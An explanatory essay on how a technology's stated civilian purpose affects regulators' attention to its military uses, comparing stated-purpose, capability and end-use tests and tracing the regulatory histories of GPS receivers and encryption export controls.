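# How a Technology's Stated Purpose Affects Regulators' Attention to Its Military Uses

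## What dual use means, and where the law asks what a product is for

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. It includes chemicals, machine tools, satellites, navigation receivers, encryption and a growing amount of software. Governments regulate part of it through export control, which requires sellers to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. They regulate another part through the ordinary civil rules for aircraft, radio transmitters or road vehicles.

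Most of these products come to market with a stated purpose, which is what the maker publicly says the product is for in its marketing, filings, terms of service or usage policy (its rules for how customers may use the product). The stated purpose is usually civilian. Satellite internet companies offer broadband to remote households, developers of self-driving cars promise safer roads, and AI companies sell assistants for writing and programming. Armed forces use or are interested in all three technologies.

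Eight cases offer evidence on whether a civilian label delays scrutiny of a technology's military use: GPS, encryption, commercial satellite imagery, consumer drones, the satellite internet service Starlink, self-driving cars, the usage policies of AI companies, and government rules for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time). Scrutiny here means an official act that addresses the military use, such as a licence condition, a listing, an investigation, a ban or a hearing. The label may be the reason scrutiny comes late, but so may the size of the market, the nationality of the maker or the fact that the user is the government's own army.

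### Definitions with and without a purpose in them

The legal definitions of dual use do not depend on the maker's purpose. The European Union's export regulation (2021) defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military purposes". *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (2013), from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, similarly defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or mass-destruction ones. The Bureau runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which also cover purely civilian goods and some purely military ones that do not warrant control under the stricter American rules on arms exports.

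So whether an exporter should apply for a licence depends mostly on lists of controlled items, not on the term "dual-use" by itself. Many entries on these lists originate in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 42 states, including the United States, Russia and Ukraine, that agrees on which arms and dual-use goods to control and leaves enforcement to each member. Its members last amended its *Control Lists* in December 2025. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items* (2025) combines the Wassenaar entries with those of three other international regimes, which cover chemical and biological weapons, missiles and nuclear supplies. Anyone exporting an item on the European list needs an authorisation.

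Philosophers and ethicists have tended to bring purpose back into the definition of dual use. In *A Note on the Definition of "Dual Use"*, the philosopher of science John Forge (2009) calls an item dual-use if there is a high enough risk that someone can use it to design or produce a weapon, or a great enough threat that someone can make it part of a makeshift one, provided that developing weapons is not the item's "intended or primary purpose". Others still use this definition; *Vision or Threat* (Schwartz, Guntrum and Reuter, 2022), a study of people who develop self-driving cars, starts from it.

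Forge uses risk and threat to keep the category small. Almost anything could hurt somebody, and a list of everything would be useless, so he wants the classification to depend on whether some group is able and willing to put the item to bad use. The category therefore changes with time and place. Ammonium nitrate is a common fertiliser, but Australia and Saudi Arabia regulate its supply because bomb-makers also use it. In a footnote, Forge gives the example of scissors, which he considers dual-use between the airport security screen and the baggage claim.

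Because of its purpose clause, Forge's definition excludes military items that turn out to have a good secondary use, such as GPS, which the US military built for itself. He calls this "a kind of reverse dual use." By "intended purpose" he means the developers' own aim, which can differ from what their company prints in a brochure. The threat can also change while the product and its stated purpose stay the same, so an official who classifies a product only once, at launch, by what its maker intends can end up with an outdated classification.

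The broad legal sense works better here, because a definition that already includes the maker's purpose is poorly suited to studying that purpose's effects. However, it covers an enormous amount. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter (2026) report an argument by a scholar named Lin that information technology does not belong in the same class as physics, biology and chemistry, because communication and information are general-purpose and do no direct harm in themselves. Even if Lin is right about harm, a product can still be dual-use in the legal sense. The label does not settle when a government should step in, and governments have three quite different tests for that.

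### Stated purpose, capability, end use

A regulator can go by what the maker says the product is for, by what the product can do, or by who will use it and how.

A stated-purpose test treats the maker's description of a product as decisive. The EU's AI Act relies on the formal legal version, "intended purpose", which classifies a product by the use its provider specifies. *The Limits of Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a research funding rule that applies a similar test. Projects must keep an "exclusive focus on civil applications", and applicants fill in an ethics checklist to show that they comply.

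A capability-based rule covers a product because of its speed, resolution, computing power or some other technical property, however it is described. The Wassenaar lists mostly work like this. The Wassenaar Arrangement's (2018) selection criteria call for controls on goods that are "major or key elements" in developing, producing, using or enhancing military capabilities. Members then weigh whether suppliers outside the member countries already sell the item, whether they can control its export effectively, and whether they can specify it clearly and objectively. The maker's marketing is not among the criteria.

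End-use and end-user controls apply to goods that are on no control list. Under Article 4 of the European Union regulation, an exporter needs an authorisation for an unlisted dual-use item if the authorities have told the exporter that the item is or may be intended for a military end-use in a country under an arms embargo. An exporter who knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether to require an authorisation. Member states may also require one when the exporter only has grounds to suspect such a use.

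A single rule in American arms-export law distinguishes between what a product was designed for, what it is mainly used for, and what its buyer intends to do with it. Under an older text of the *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, the State Department's rules for weapons, the department considered whether an article was "inherently military in character" and whether its main application was military. The Code of Federal Regulations (1999) allowed the department to list an article specifically designed or adapted for a military application if it had neither predominant civil applications nor a civil equivalent in performance. The department could also list a military design with civil uses if its military or intelligence value made control necessary. Both texts treated the buyer's intended use after export as irrelevant. Under the slightly softer wording of the Code of Federal Regulations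 (2022), intended use "by itself, is not a factor".

A hypothetical company sells a camera module for small drones, with image-recognition software that picks out diseased plants. The brochure says it is for inspecting crops, and the terms of service forbid military use. *The challenges of regulating dual-use technologies in arms control*, from bidt, a Bavarian research institute on digital transformation, gives agricultural drones as an example of civilian AI use, and image recognition for military decisions as an example of military use. Finding a small, odd-looking patch in a large field is a general skill, so someone could retrain the software on pictures of trucks to look for trucks.

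By stated purpose, the module is a farm tool. It stays a farm tool whoever buys it, and no military question comes up.

If the test is capability, the answer depends on the product itself, and an actual rule can be used to check this. In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) put a category of imagery software under export control, requiring a licence for every destination except Canada because the software might give "a significant military or intelligence advantage". *Export Controls for Geospatial Imagery Software Extended*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes the scope more exactly as software specially designed for training a deep convolutional neural network (a type of network much used for images) to automate the analysis of geospatial imagery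 and point clouds, which are sets of measured points in three dimensions.

Suppose the crop company is American and exports in 2021. A module that only runs a finished network would probably fall outside the rule. A version with a kit that lets agronomists train the network on aerial maps to recognise new pests could well fall inside it, even if both are sold with the same brochure. The phrase "specially designed" makes purpose somewhat relevant to a technical rule, but only the purpose of the design, however the product is advertised.

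Under an end-use test, the answer depends on the buyer. Suppose the company is European and the module is on no list. The company needs a licence if the authorities tell it that a factory in an embargoed country means to build the module into an exploding drone. It can sell the module to a fruit growers' cooperative in the same country without one. An infantry unit there that buys ten modules and flies them, unmodified, over a front line is a harder case. The European Union's definition of military end-use covers incorporation into listed military items, equipment for producing such items, and unfinished products for a plant that makes them. Read strictly, it doesn't cover soldiers who use an unmodified farm drone. The Wassenaar Arrangement's model definition for its members is wider and covers any use in conjunction with an item on the military list.

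| Buyer of the crop module | Stated purpose | Capability | End use or end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm cooperative abroad | Farm tool | Licence only if the kit contains listed software | No licence |
| Arms factory in an embargoed country | Farm tool | Licence only if the kit contains listed software | Licence, once the authorities inform the exporter |
| The maker's own national army | Farm tool | No export, so no licence | No export, so no licence |

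In practice the tests overlap. Authorities learn about end use largely from paperwork, and a buyer who writes "crop inspection" on an end-user statement is also stating a purpose. That statement is as easy to falsify as a brochure, but officials can check a buyer by visiting the site or looking up the owners. A brochure is addressed to everyone and doesn't commit any particular buyer to a use.

### How a civilian label could slow officials down

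The label can affect scrutiny through the choice of agency, through the choice of rule, and through what officials think to look for.

A drone sold to farmers goes to an aviation authority, and a car goes to a road-safety authority. Their staff know about collisions but have no mandate to consider artillery spotting. The United States similarly divides products between the State Department's arms rules and the Commerce Department's rules for most other goods. Under the 1999 text, an article's predominant civil applications could help keep it out of the State Department's jurisdiction. The test was actual civil use, so a civilian slogan alone would not have been enough. If the choice of agency delays attention to military use, one would expect a civil regulator to spend years on the product's civil issues while its military use continues, and the delay to end when the file moves to another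 office.

Regulators must then determine which rule applies. The UK government (2013) puts items "specifically designed or modified for military use" in one category of its control lists and dual-use items in another. A product that fits neither category needs a licence only if an end-use control applies to it. The Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* notes that both the Wassenaar Arrangement and the EU regulation also exclude software that is "generally available to the public", so a company that sells to everybody may avoid controls that would apply to one selling to a few specialists. This kind of delay is recognisable because officials know about the military use and say so, but have no rule to apply until someone writes one.

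Export regulations can take a long time to write for reasons unrelated to any label. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, recounts that the EU began reviewing its 2009 export regulation in 2011 and had a new version only in 2021, after work by the Commission, the Parliament and the Council. Control lists change faster. Britain updates its own about twice a year, and the American imagery rule took effect before any international agreement. The US government proposed the same control to the Wassenaar Arrangement within the first year, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) still had to extend the American measure a second time, to three years in all.

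The effect on what officials look for is the most interesting of these routes and the hardest to document, because people seldom write down what did not occur to them. The funding checklist suggests how it might work. An applicant with a civilian project ticks the box, the reviewer sees the tick, and neither has any reason to ask who else might want the results. Evans (2009), in *Technological Ambiguity & the Wassenaar Arrangement*, an Oxford thesis, describes a long contest in export control between treating dual-use technology as something to define and withhold from adversaries and treating it as something to market. A civilian label presumably favours the marketing view. Evidence that lack of attention was the obstacle would be a case where an agency had both the authority and the rule it needed but acted only after a newspaper or battlefield report pointed out the military use.

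### Other reasons for a delay

Regulators may leave a product alone because of its civilian market rather than its stated purpose. Millions of people may own it, foreign firms may make it too, and a licence rule may hurt domestic sellers without stopping any army. The Wassenaar criteria include this reasoning, and a note to the arrangement's stricter Sensitive List excludes "general commercially applied materials or components". Forge also thinks, on ethical grounds, that it is pointless to classify readily available goods as dual-use when nobody can control their supply, though he admits that "can" is vague and that it is unclear how hard a government should try first. Because a mass-market product nearly always has a civilian description, separating the effect of the market from that of the description requires a mass-market product that its maker openly offers to armies, or a niche product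 with a purely civilian description.

The effect of a company's nationality is easier to isolate. If a government acts quickly against a foreign company but slowly or never against a domestic one that sells a similar product under a similar description, the description cannot explain the difference.

Lobbying makes it hard to tell whether a product's civilian label influences legislators. A company that opposes a new control is likely to tell legislators that its product is for farmers, and they may repeat this in public. If they would have yielded to the company anyway, the civilian purpose was their justification, not the cause. Records of who met whom help a little in telling the two apart, but public justifications are less helpful than one would like.

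A state's own forces are also exempt, formally or in practice. Export control applies when something leaves the country or passes to a foreigner, so a sale to the home army mostly falls outside it, as the last row of the table shows. The imagery rule's only licence exception was for shipments by or to US government agencies. Forge notes that the most advanced states both control dual-use items and have first access to them, and that only internal politics or voluntary moratoriums by weapons scientists could restrain these states. So when the user is the regulator's own government, the regulator's silence may have nothing to do with how a company describes its product.

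### Measuring the lag

Because of that exemption, "military use" is too broad a category. The user may be the home army, a rival state or an armed group, and the scrutiny may come from a home regulator, a foreign government or a court. One ministry may buy a drone while another bans its import. Unlike regulators and governments, courts wait for somebody to bring a case, so the date of a judgment reflects the litigant's timing as much as official interest.

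The record for each technology consists of the date of its civilian release, the first documented military use or interest, the first scrutiny of that use, and the event that triggered the scrutiny. The lag is the time from the military use or interest to the scrutiny. Suppose the crop module goes on sale in March 2021, reporters photograph a militia using it in June 2022, and a government restricts its export in September 2023. The lag is 15 months. If the government had instead listed that type of software in January 2020, before the product's release, the lag would be minus 29 months. Negative lags are important evidence because they show that a civilian label did not prevent early action.

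The measured lag is rough. Armies hide some of what they use, so the first documented use is later than the real one and the lag looks too short. Governments also hide some of their scrutiny, for instance in classified licence conditions, which makes the lag look too long. Military interest usually precedes use, often by years, so the lag also depends on which of the two it is measured from. It is worth recording what triggered the scrutiny, because lags of equal length can have different causes. If an agency acts when a company drops its civilian description and seeks military buyers, the agency was probably paying attention to the description. If it acts on the day it learns who owns the company, the description had probably not been delaying it.

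## GPS: a military system given a civilian purpose

The US Department of Defense built the Global Positioning System (GPS) satellites for its own forces, and presidents later offered the signal to everyone, which is why Forge counts GPS as reverse dual use. Officials in Washington could not overlook the military uses, because the military ran the system. If restrictions on GPS came late or left gaps, the cause must be something other than a civilian label.

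### From the 1983 shootdown to the 1996 policy

On 1 September 1983 the Soviet military shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, a passenger jet from New York, killing all 269 people on board. Soviet officers later said they had taken it for a spy plane. Fifteen days after the attack, White House deputy press secretary Speakes announced that civilian aircraft could use GPS once it became operational, which he expected in 1988 (Speakes, 1983, *Statement by Deputy Press Secretary Speakes on the Soviet Attack*).

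The 1983 Soviet attack on a Korean airliner only sped up civilian GPS service, according to Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014), although people often describe Reagan as having opened a purely military system. The White House's *U.S. Global Positioning System Policy* (1996) describes GPS as "designed as a dual-use system", with the primary purpose of making American and allied forces more effective. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) calls it "originally developed by the Department of Defense as a military system". The two descriptions differ on how early civilian use entered the plan, but both put military use first.

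The policy of 29 March 1996 gave GPS an official civilian purpose. Its goals included encouraging "peaceful civil, commercial and scientific applications worldwide", free of direct charges. It made the Department of Transportation the lead agency for civil matters, with responsibility for promoting commercial uses. The Defense Department kept the satellites and a more accurate service for the military and other authorised users, and became responsible for preventing hostile use of GPS without unduly disrupting civilian use. The two departments jointly chaired the board that managed the system. GPS therefore remained under a department with a mandate to consider weapons even after it gained a civilian purpose.

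Civilian users had complained for years that the government degraded their signal. Under the policy, the government also intended to stop doing so within a decade, and from 2000 the president would decide each year whether to continue.

### How Selective Availability worked

A GPS receiver finds its position by timing signals from satellites, each of which broadcasts the time and a description of its orbit. The receiver converts each signal's travel time into a distance. With four satellites, it can solve for its three coordinates and the error in its cheap clock.

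Under Selective Availability, the official name for the degradation, the operators made the satellites' clock signals wander ("dithering") and altered the broadcast orbital data, according to *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, a US government briefing from 2000. The changes followed a code, so authorised users could remove them. Everyone else had a horizontal error of about 100 metres, meaning that 95% of position fixes fell within that distance of the true position. The error also varied in a way that stopped civilians from quickly averaging it out.

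Selective Availability needed only a small clock error. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock that is wrong by 80 billionths makes the satellite seem 24 metres too near or too far. The National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995) attributes a typical error of that size to Selective Availability. The next largest source, the delay in the upper atmosphere, contributed 7.0 metres, and satellite clock and orbit errors contributed 3.6. Receiver noise, reflected signals and the lower atmosphere added 1.5, 1.2 and 0.7 metres.

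Because the errors are independent, they combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, giving a distance error of 25.3 metres with Selective Availability and 8.1 without it. Multiplying by a factor for how the satellites are spread across the sky (2 is a cautious value) converts this to a position error, and doubling that covers roughly 95% of fixes. The result is 101 metres with Selective Availability on, close to the official figure, and 33 with it off. The second figure was too high, as engineers had already measured errors of 5 to 10 metres with it off.

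The Defense Department turned on Selective Availability, a deliberate error in the civilian signal, for all its Block II satellites, the generation then going into orbit, on 25 March 1990. It set the error to zero in September 1990 to support Operation Desert Storm, the campaign against Iraq, and restored it on 1 July 1991. Zeroing the error helps only people whose receivers cannot remove it, so some American or allied troops were presumably navigating with civilian receivers, and the restriction would have hindered them.

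Civilians also found a way to correct the error deliberately added to their signal. In differential GPS, a reference station compares its known position with the one GPS gives and broadcasts the correction to nearby receivers, which have nearly the same error. This brought accuracy to between 1 and 7 metres. The US Coast Guard ran such a service for ships, correcting an error that another part of the government had introduced.

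### The end of the degradation

Clinton ended Selective Availability at the first annual review, on the recommendation of the Secretary of Defense. In his statement of 1 May 2000, he promised that civilians would be able to determine positions "up to 10 times more accurately" than before. The talking points put the switch-off at midnight GMT, but *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability*, a government web page, shows errors dropping sharply at about 04:05 GMT on 2 May, just after midnight in Washington.

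At a reference station in Erlanger, Kentucky, 95% of positions fell within 45.0 metres on 1 May and within 6.3 metres on 3 May. The official figure was 100 metres before Selective Availability ended, and *Civilian Benefits of Discontinuing Selective Availability* forecast 20 metres afterwards. The station did better than both figures partly because its receiver used two frequencies to cancel the atmospheric delay, which an ordinary handheld set could not do, and partly because the official figures were conservative. By January 2017 the government's *GPS Accuracy* page listed accuracy better than 2.168 metres for high-quality civilian receivers.

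Clinton gave security reasons as well as commercial ones. Threat assessments had concluded that ending the degradation would have "minimal impact on national security", and the military had shown that it could deny GPS signals in a chosen region. Selective Availability, according to the government's *Frequently Asked Questions*, could only degrade the signal worldwide. According to the talking points, an estimated four million-plus receivers were in use, and sales were expected to reach $8 billion in 2000. Selective Availability was costing a growing American industry a good deal, even though differential GPS could defeat it and troops had needed it switched off during a war.

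### Speed and altitude limits

Governments also restrict GPS receivers. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an informal group of states that agree on which missiles and missile parts to control, and each member writes the list into its own export law. According to an older edition of the *MTCR Handbook*, a guide to the listed items from some time after April 1996, the regime initially controlled GPS receivers that could provide navigation data both at speeds above 515 metres per second (1,000 knots) and at altitudes above 18 kilometres (60,000 feet).

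By the time the MTCR (2017) published its handbook, members had raised the speed limit to 600 metres per second and dropped the altitude condition. The limit now applied to receivers "designed or modified for airborne applications". The MTCR (2024) annex keeps the same speed limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control of Military Electronic Equipment and Other Items* (2018) copied the missile regime's text into the US export list as entry 7A105. Ordinary commercial receivers fall under 7A994, a much less restrictive entry. The *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) cites the March 2024 annex as the source for the missile items on the European Union's list.

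Regulators can set a speed threshold instead of judging what a receiver will be used for, because ballistic missiles travel much faster than cars and airliners. A car on a motorway moves at about 36 metres per second and an airliner at about 250. If air resistance and the curvature of the Earth are ignored, a missile launched at 45 degrees has a range of *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A missile with a range of 300 kilometres, the distance the regime uses to define its main categories, therefore needs a launch speed of √(9.8 × 300,000), or about 1,700 metres per second, and rises to a quarter of its range, 75 kilometres.

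| Vehicle | Speed (m/s) | Height (km) | Over both older limits (515 m/s and 18 km)? | Over the present limit (600 m/s)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 36 | 0 | No | No |
| Propeller-driven attack drone | 50 | Under 5 | No | No |
| Airliner | 250 | 11 | No | No |
| Ballistic missile, 300 km range | 1,700 | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| Scientific satellite | 7,500 | 700 | Yes | Yes |

A ballistic missile steers mainly while its engine burns and then coasts, so its accuracy depends on knowing its position and speed when the engine stops. A receiver that stops working at 600 metres per second fails at about a third of the speed this missile must reach. By the same formula, a rocket that reaches only 600 metres per second has a range of about 37 kilometres.

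The airliner, by contrast, stays well below the line. Hardly anyone but a rocket builder needs a receiver that works above it, so export officials can disregard what the maker advertises or the buyer promises. The older handbook says the fast receivers have capabilities "required primarily by rocket systems" and few other uses.

Satellites are the main civilian exception. NASA was already using GPS receivers in orbit in 2000, and the regime allows listed receivers to be exported as part of a satellite or a crewed aircraft. Space launchers are harder to exempt because a rocket carrying a weather satellite needs the same navigation as a missile, and the regime lists launchers and missiles together.

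Inspectors cannot always tell controlled and uncontrolled receivers apart either. The two may look identical because the limits are set in firmware, the software built into the receiver's chips. Both handbooks advise officials to identify receivers by model, serial number and paperwork.

### Weapons slower than an airliner

A speed limit on GPS receivers that exempts airliners also exempts any weapon that flies no faster. That includes most cruise missiles and the propeller-driven attack drones that Russia has launched at Ukraine since 2022. A regulator could cover the drones only with a limit below 50 metres per second, which would also cover every airliner, most light aircraft and some trains.

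Governments knew early on that commercial GPS receivers could guide slow weapons. The older handbook, which set the 515 m/s speed limit, notes that these receivers were already guiding unmanned aircraft, including cruise missiles. Selective Availability did restrict these weapons, because an error of 100 metres matters a great deal when the warhead is small. Its end in 2000 removed the restriction that affected them most, although differential GPS had already weakened it.

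The missile regime does control some receivers for slow aircraft. One clause covers any receiver designed or modified for the systems in Item 1.A of the regime's annex, which are rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. The clause does not cover an ordinary receiver installed unmodified, or one designed specially for a lighter drone. Most attack drones carry far less than 500 kilograms, and those that can fly 300 kilometres fall under Item 19.A.2, which the clause leaves out. The next clause, on heat-resistant military electronics, covers parts for systems under both items, so the drafters could have included the lighter drones in the receiver clause.

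The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* describes a March 2018 U.S. proposal to loosen rules for drones under a set maximum speed, but not for cruise missiles.

Since 2000 the American defence against hostile use of GPS has been to deny the signal locally, so it matters whether a weapon's receiver can resist jamming. The regime controls airborne receivers with specially designed anti-jam features, such as antennas that turn a blind spot toward the jammer. A note exempts anti-jam and decryption equipment designed for "commercial, civil or Safety of Life" services, but the speed limit applies to civilian designs too. American entry 7A005, which covers receivers with adaptive antennas, has no civil exemption.

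That American control had a gap because of a clerical error, which had nothing to do with how anyone marketed the receivers. In October 2016 the State Department removed these receivers from its arms list so that the Commerce Department could take them over, but Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security failed to update its own entry. The bureau corrected this on 20 December 2018, 26 months later, and expected 12 licence applications a year as a result.

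End-use controls are the main way to regulate an ordinary GPS receiver in a slow drone, and they depend on the authorities knowing about the drone factory.

### The dates and the lag

Military interest in GPS came first because the Defense Department developed the system. The United States offered GPS to civilian aircraft on 16 September 1983, and the military first restricted the civilian signal on 25 March 1990, six and a half years later, when the service Speakes had promised was still incomplete. The earliest sign that soldiers relied on the civilian signal came in September 1990, when the military set the signal's deliberate error to zero. Measured from then, the lag is about minus six months, because the restriction came earlier. The military imposed the restriction on its own system, and no incident prompted it.

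Export controls have not yet caught up with the use of commercial receivers in slow weapons. The missile regime's members had already described this use in their older handbook, yet the European list of November 2025 still rested on an annex whose speed threshold was too high to cover it. The receivers' civilian label therefore cannot have hidden the problem from them. The likelier obstacles are that millions of receivers are already in use and that no speed threshold separates an attack drone from a light aircraft.

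## Encryption: a civilian product first treated as a weapon

Encryption uses an algorithm and a secret number, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Each additional bit in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, so breaking a well-designed cipher with a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as much work as breaking one with a 40-bit key.

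Like GPS, encryption was a military technology before it had a mass civilian market. The Defense Department owned the GPS satellites and could change their signal at any time, but companies, academics and hobbyists wrote much of the civilian encryption software. Export control was the government's main means of regulating them, and until 1996 the government classed most of their products as weapons.

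### Why encryption was on the munitions list

For decades after the Second World War, nearly all buyers of cryptographic equipment were governments. According to Diffie and Landau's *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (2000), the United States therefore put all cryptography on its munitions list, whatever its function or intended use. Diffie, a co-inventor of public-key cryptography, and Landau both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems and opposed the controls.

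The State Department's arms rules covered any system or software "with the capability of maintaining secrecy or confidentiality", and officials read this rule broadly. The State Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, claimed control even over products that contained no encryption but had a socket where users could plug in their own. The National Research Council reported this in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study ordered by Congress.

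The study committee thought the controls had two aims. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, which makes foreign communications harder to intercept. The other was to monitor American companies, which had to show officials how a product worked when they sought a licence for it.

Officials exempted some civilian uses. Products "specifically intended for use only in banking or money transactions" could have encryption of any strength, because the security agencies wanted a well-protected financial system and banks were then the main customers. This exemption depended on intended use, which the arms rules otherwise treated as irrelevant.

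A 1992 agreement with the industry limited mass-market software to 40-bit keys. The committee could find no analytical basis for that figure and suspected it was a political compromise. In 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) also found one in eight days, using a single $83,000 computer that tried 830,000 keys a second. At that rate, searching all 2⁴⁰ keys (about 1.1 trillion) takes 15 days, and searching all 56-bit keys takes about 2,750 years.

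Diffie and Landau compare the limit to classifying guns by calibre. Artillery has no civilian use, so the method works fairly well for guns. But a bank that transfers a billion dollars needs a cipher as strong as one that protects a top-secret message.

### PGP and the Clipper chip

In June 1991 the American software engineer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. It spread around the world, and the US Customs Service began a criminal investigation into how it had left the country.

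Zimmermann (1993), in *Testimony of Philip Zimmermann*, made the civilian case for encryption to a House subcommittee. He argued that governments could scan email for keywords on a scale that was never practical with paper letters, and said Amnesty International was already using his program, PGP, to protect its people overseas. He said a Boeing executive who took PGP to the Paris air show on a laptop might be committing a federal crime. He also argued that control was futile, since he had written PGP from published literature and others could do the same. He considered the 56-bit limit that some in Congress hoped to reach already out of date, because a researcher had designed a $1 million machine that could try every 56-bit key in seven hours.

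These arguments were of little use as a legal defence because the arms rules depended on what the software could do. During the investigation, Zimmermann's lawyers advised him not to talk about its human rights uses, according to The Independent's *Meet Big Brother's worst nightmare*. Prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, as IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) records, and gave no reason. Diffie and Landau suspect that one factor was a book in which MIT Press had printed PGP's source code in a typeface that computers could easily scan. The government did not challenge the implied claim that the First Amendment protected the book.

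Meanwhile the Clinton administration wanted to allow civilian encryption and still be able to decrypt it. On 16 April 1993 it announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a classified government algorithm. Two separate custodians would each hold part of every chip's key, and officials with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts. In the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993), the administration acknowledged that encryption protected bank transfers, email and business secrets, and warned that terrorists and drug dealers could use it too.

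The following February the administration made the chip a voluntary federal standard and promised to let companies export it to most countries. It continued to restrict the most sophisticated encryption, partly "to preserve our own foreign intelligence gathering capability" (White House, *Statement of the Press Secretary*, 1994). The chip found few buyers. Officials now said publicly that encryption had legitimate civilian uses, but they kept the controls.

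### Bernstein's lawsuit

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, argued that the controls violated his freedom of speech. He had noticed that the arms rules covered encryption but not one-way hash functions, which condense an input into a short output that nobody can feasibly reverse. To show that this made little sense, he wrote Snuffle, a program of less than four printed pages that turns a hash function into a cipher. The State Department told him that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence to publish the code, a set of instructions in English and, at first, even his academic paper.

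Bernstein sued in February 1995. Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code was speech, and in December that the arms rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint, a restriction on speech before publication. In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, voted two to one to affirm her later judgment against the Commerce Department's replacement rules. The majority accepted that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadlines and provided no judicial review.

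The government based its argument on what encryption software could do. The NSA recommended controlling the software "solely on the basis of what it does", whatever ideas the exporter meant to convey. The dissenting judge, T.G. Nelson, largely agreed, reasoning that most people who want encryption code want to encrypt something with it rather than read it. The judges disagreed about whether code was a tool or a text, and did not have to decide whether Snuffle was civilian or military.

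The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 to rehear the case before a larger panel, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the case went back to Judge Patel in April 2000, and in 2003 she found that Bernstein lacked standing to challenge the new rules.

### From the State Department to the Commerce Department

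On 15 November 1996, about three weeks before Patel's ruling against the arms rules, President Clinton ordered most encryption off the munitions list. In *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (1996), he gave three reasons: people increasingly used encryption to protect their privacy "in nonmilitary contexts", the market for it mattered to the American economy, and the Commerce Department could control exports without harming national security. Products designed or adapted for military applications stayed on the list.

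The transfer officially made encryption dual-use but left nearly all of it under export controls. The controls applied to all destinations, and officials initially reviewed products case by case. Diffie and Landau note that the licensing staff moved from the State Department along with the work. The Commerce Department normally has to consider whether foreign firms sell an equivalent product, but a White House executive order issued the same day did not require it to grant licences or lift controls on encryption for that reason.

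The administration then let companies export 56-bit products during 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems with key recovery, which would give the authorities a way to obtain the keys. It relaxed the rules for 56-bit products early, in September 1998. In December the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to lift export controls on mass-market products with keys of up to 64 bits, although customers by then wanted 128.

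In 1999 a bill to loosen export controls on encryption passed five House committees. On 16 September, before it reached the floor, Vice President Al Gore, then running for president, announced that the administration would make similar changes itself. Under the rule of 14 January 2000, key length hardly mattered. Companies could export "retail" products, those sold widely and in volume without customisation or much support, after a single government review meant to take 30 days. For other products, the rules depended mainly on the customer. The *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) of the Bureau of Export Administration, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, lists the power to review sales to foreign governments and military organisations among the policy's main principles. In June 2000 the European Union ended most controls on trade with its own members and close partners, and the United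 States did much the same in July.

### Primary function and the mass-market exception

The present rules depend on what a product is mainly for and how it is sold. In December 2009 the Wassenaar members agreed to release products in which encryption merely supports some other function, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption Export Controls* (2010) brought the change into American law. The Bureau of Industry and Security later reworded the note to state what the rules cover, without changing its scope. Entry 5A002.a of the American list now covers three kinds of product:

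- items with information security as a primary function
- digital communications or networking systems
- computers and other items with information storage or processing as a primary function

The encryption must also protect the confidentiality of data and use a key longer than 56 bits, or the equivalent. Another clause covers products that use encryption for a secondary function, such as the telephone in a car, but only when the built-in component would be controlled if sold on its own. The Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department's list has the same "primary function" wording.

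The Bureau of Industry and Security's current guidance, *5A002 a.1-a.5*, describes an item's primary function as "the obvious or main purpose of the item". Entry 5A002 does not cover a vending machine that sends an encrypted message when it runs out of soda, because the machine's main purpose is to sell drinks. It also does not cover a child's laptop that connects only to a literacy site, but it does cover an ordinary laptop.

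The mass-market exception then removes many products from the entry. It applies to products that the public can buy without restriction through ordinary retail channels and install without much help from the supplier, provided that users cannot easily change the encryption. A rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) extended it to products with keys longer than 64 bits. Mass-market products go into a separate entry that is not subject to the national security controls or the special encryption controls, and companies can classify many of these products themselves.

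A messaging app for text, pictures and video is a communications product, so it falls under 5A002.a or its software equivalent. If anyone can download it from an app store, it will normally qualify as mass-market, and the company can send it to most countries without a licence. Its classification stays the same even if an army downloads it. An app that lets customers of a car repair shop talk to their mechanic is outside the entry, even if it uses the same cipher, because it communicates only about repairs.

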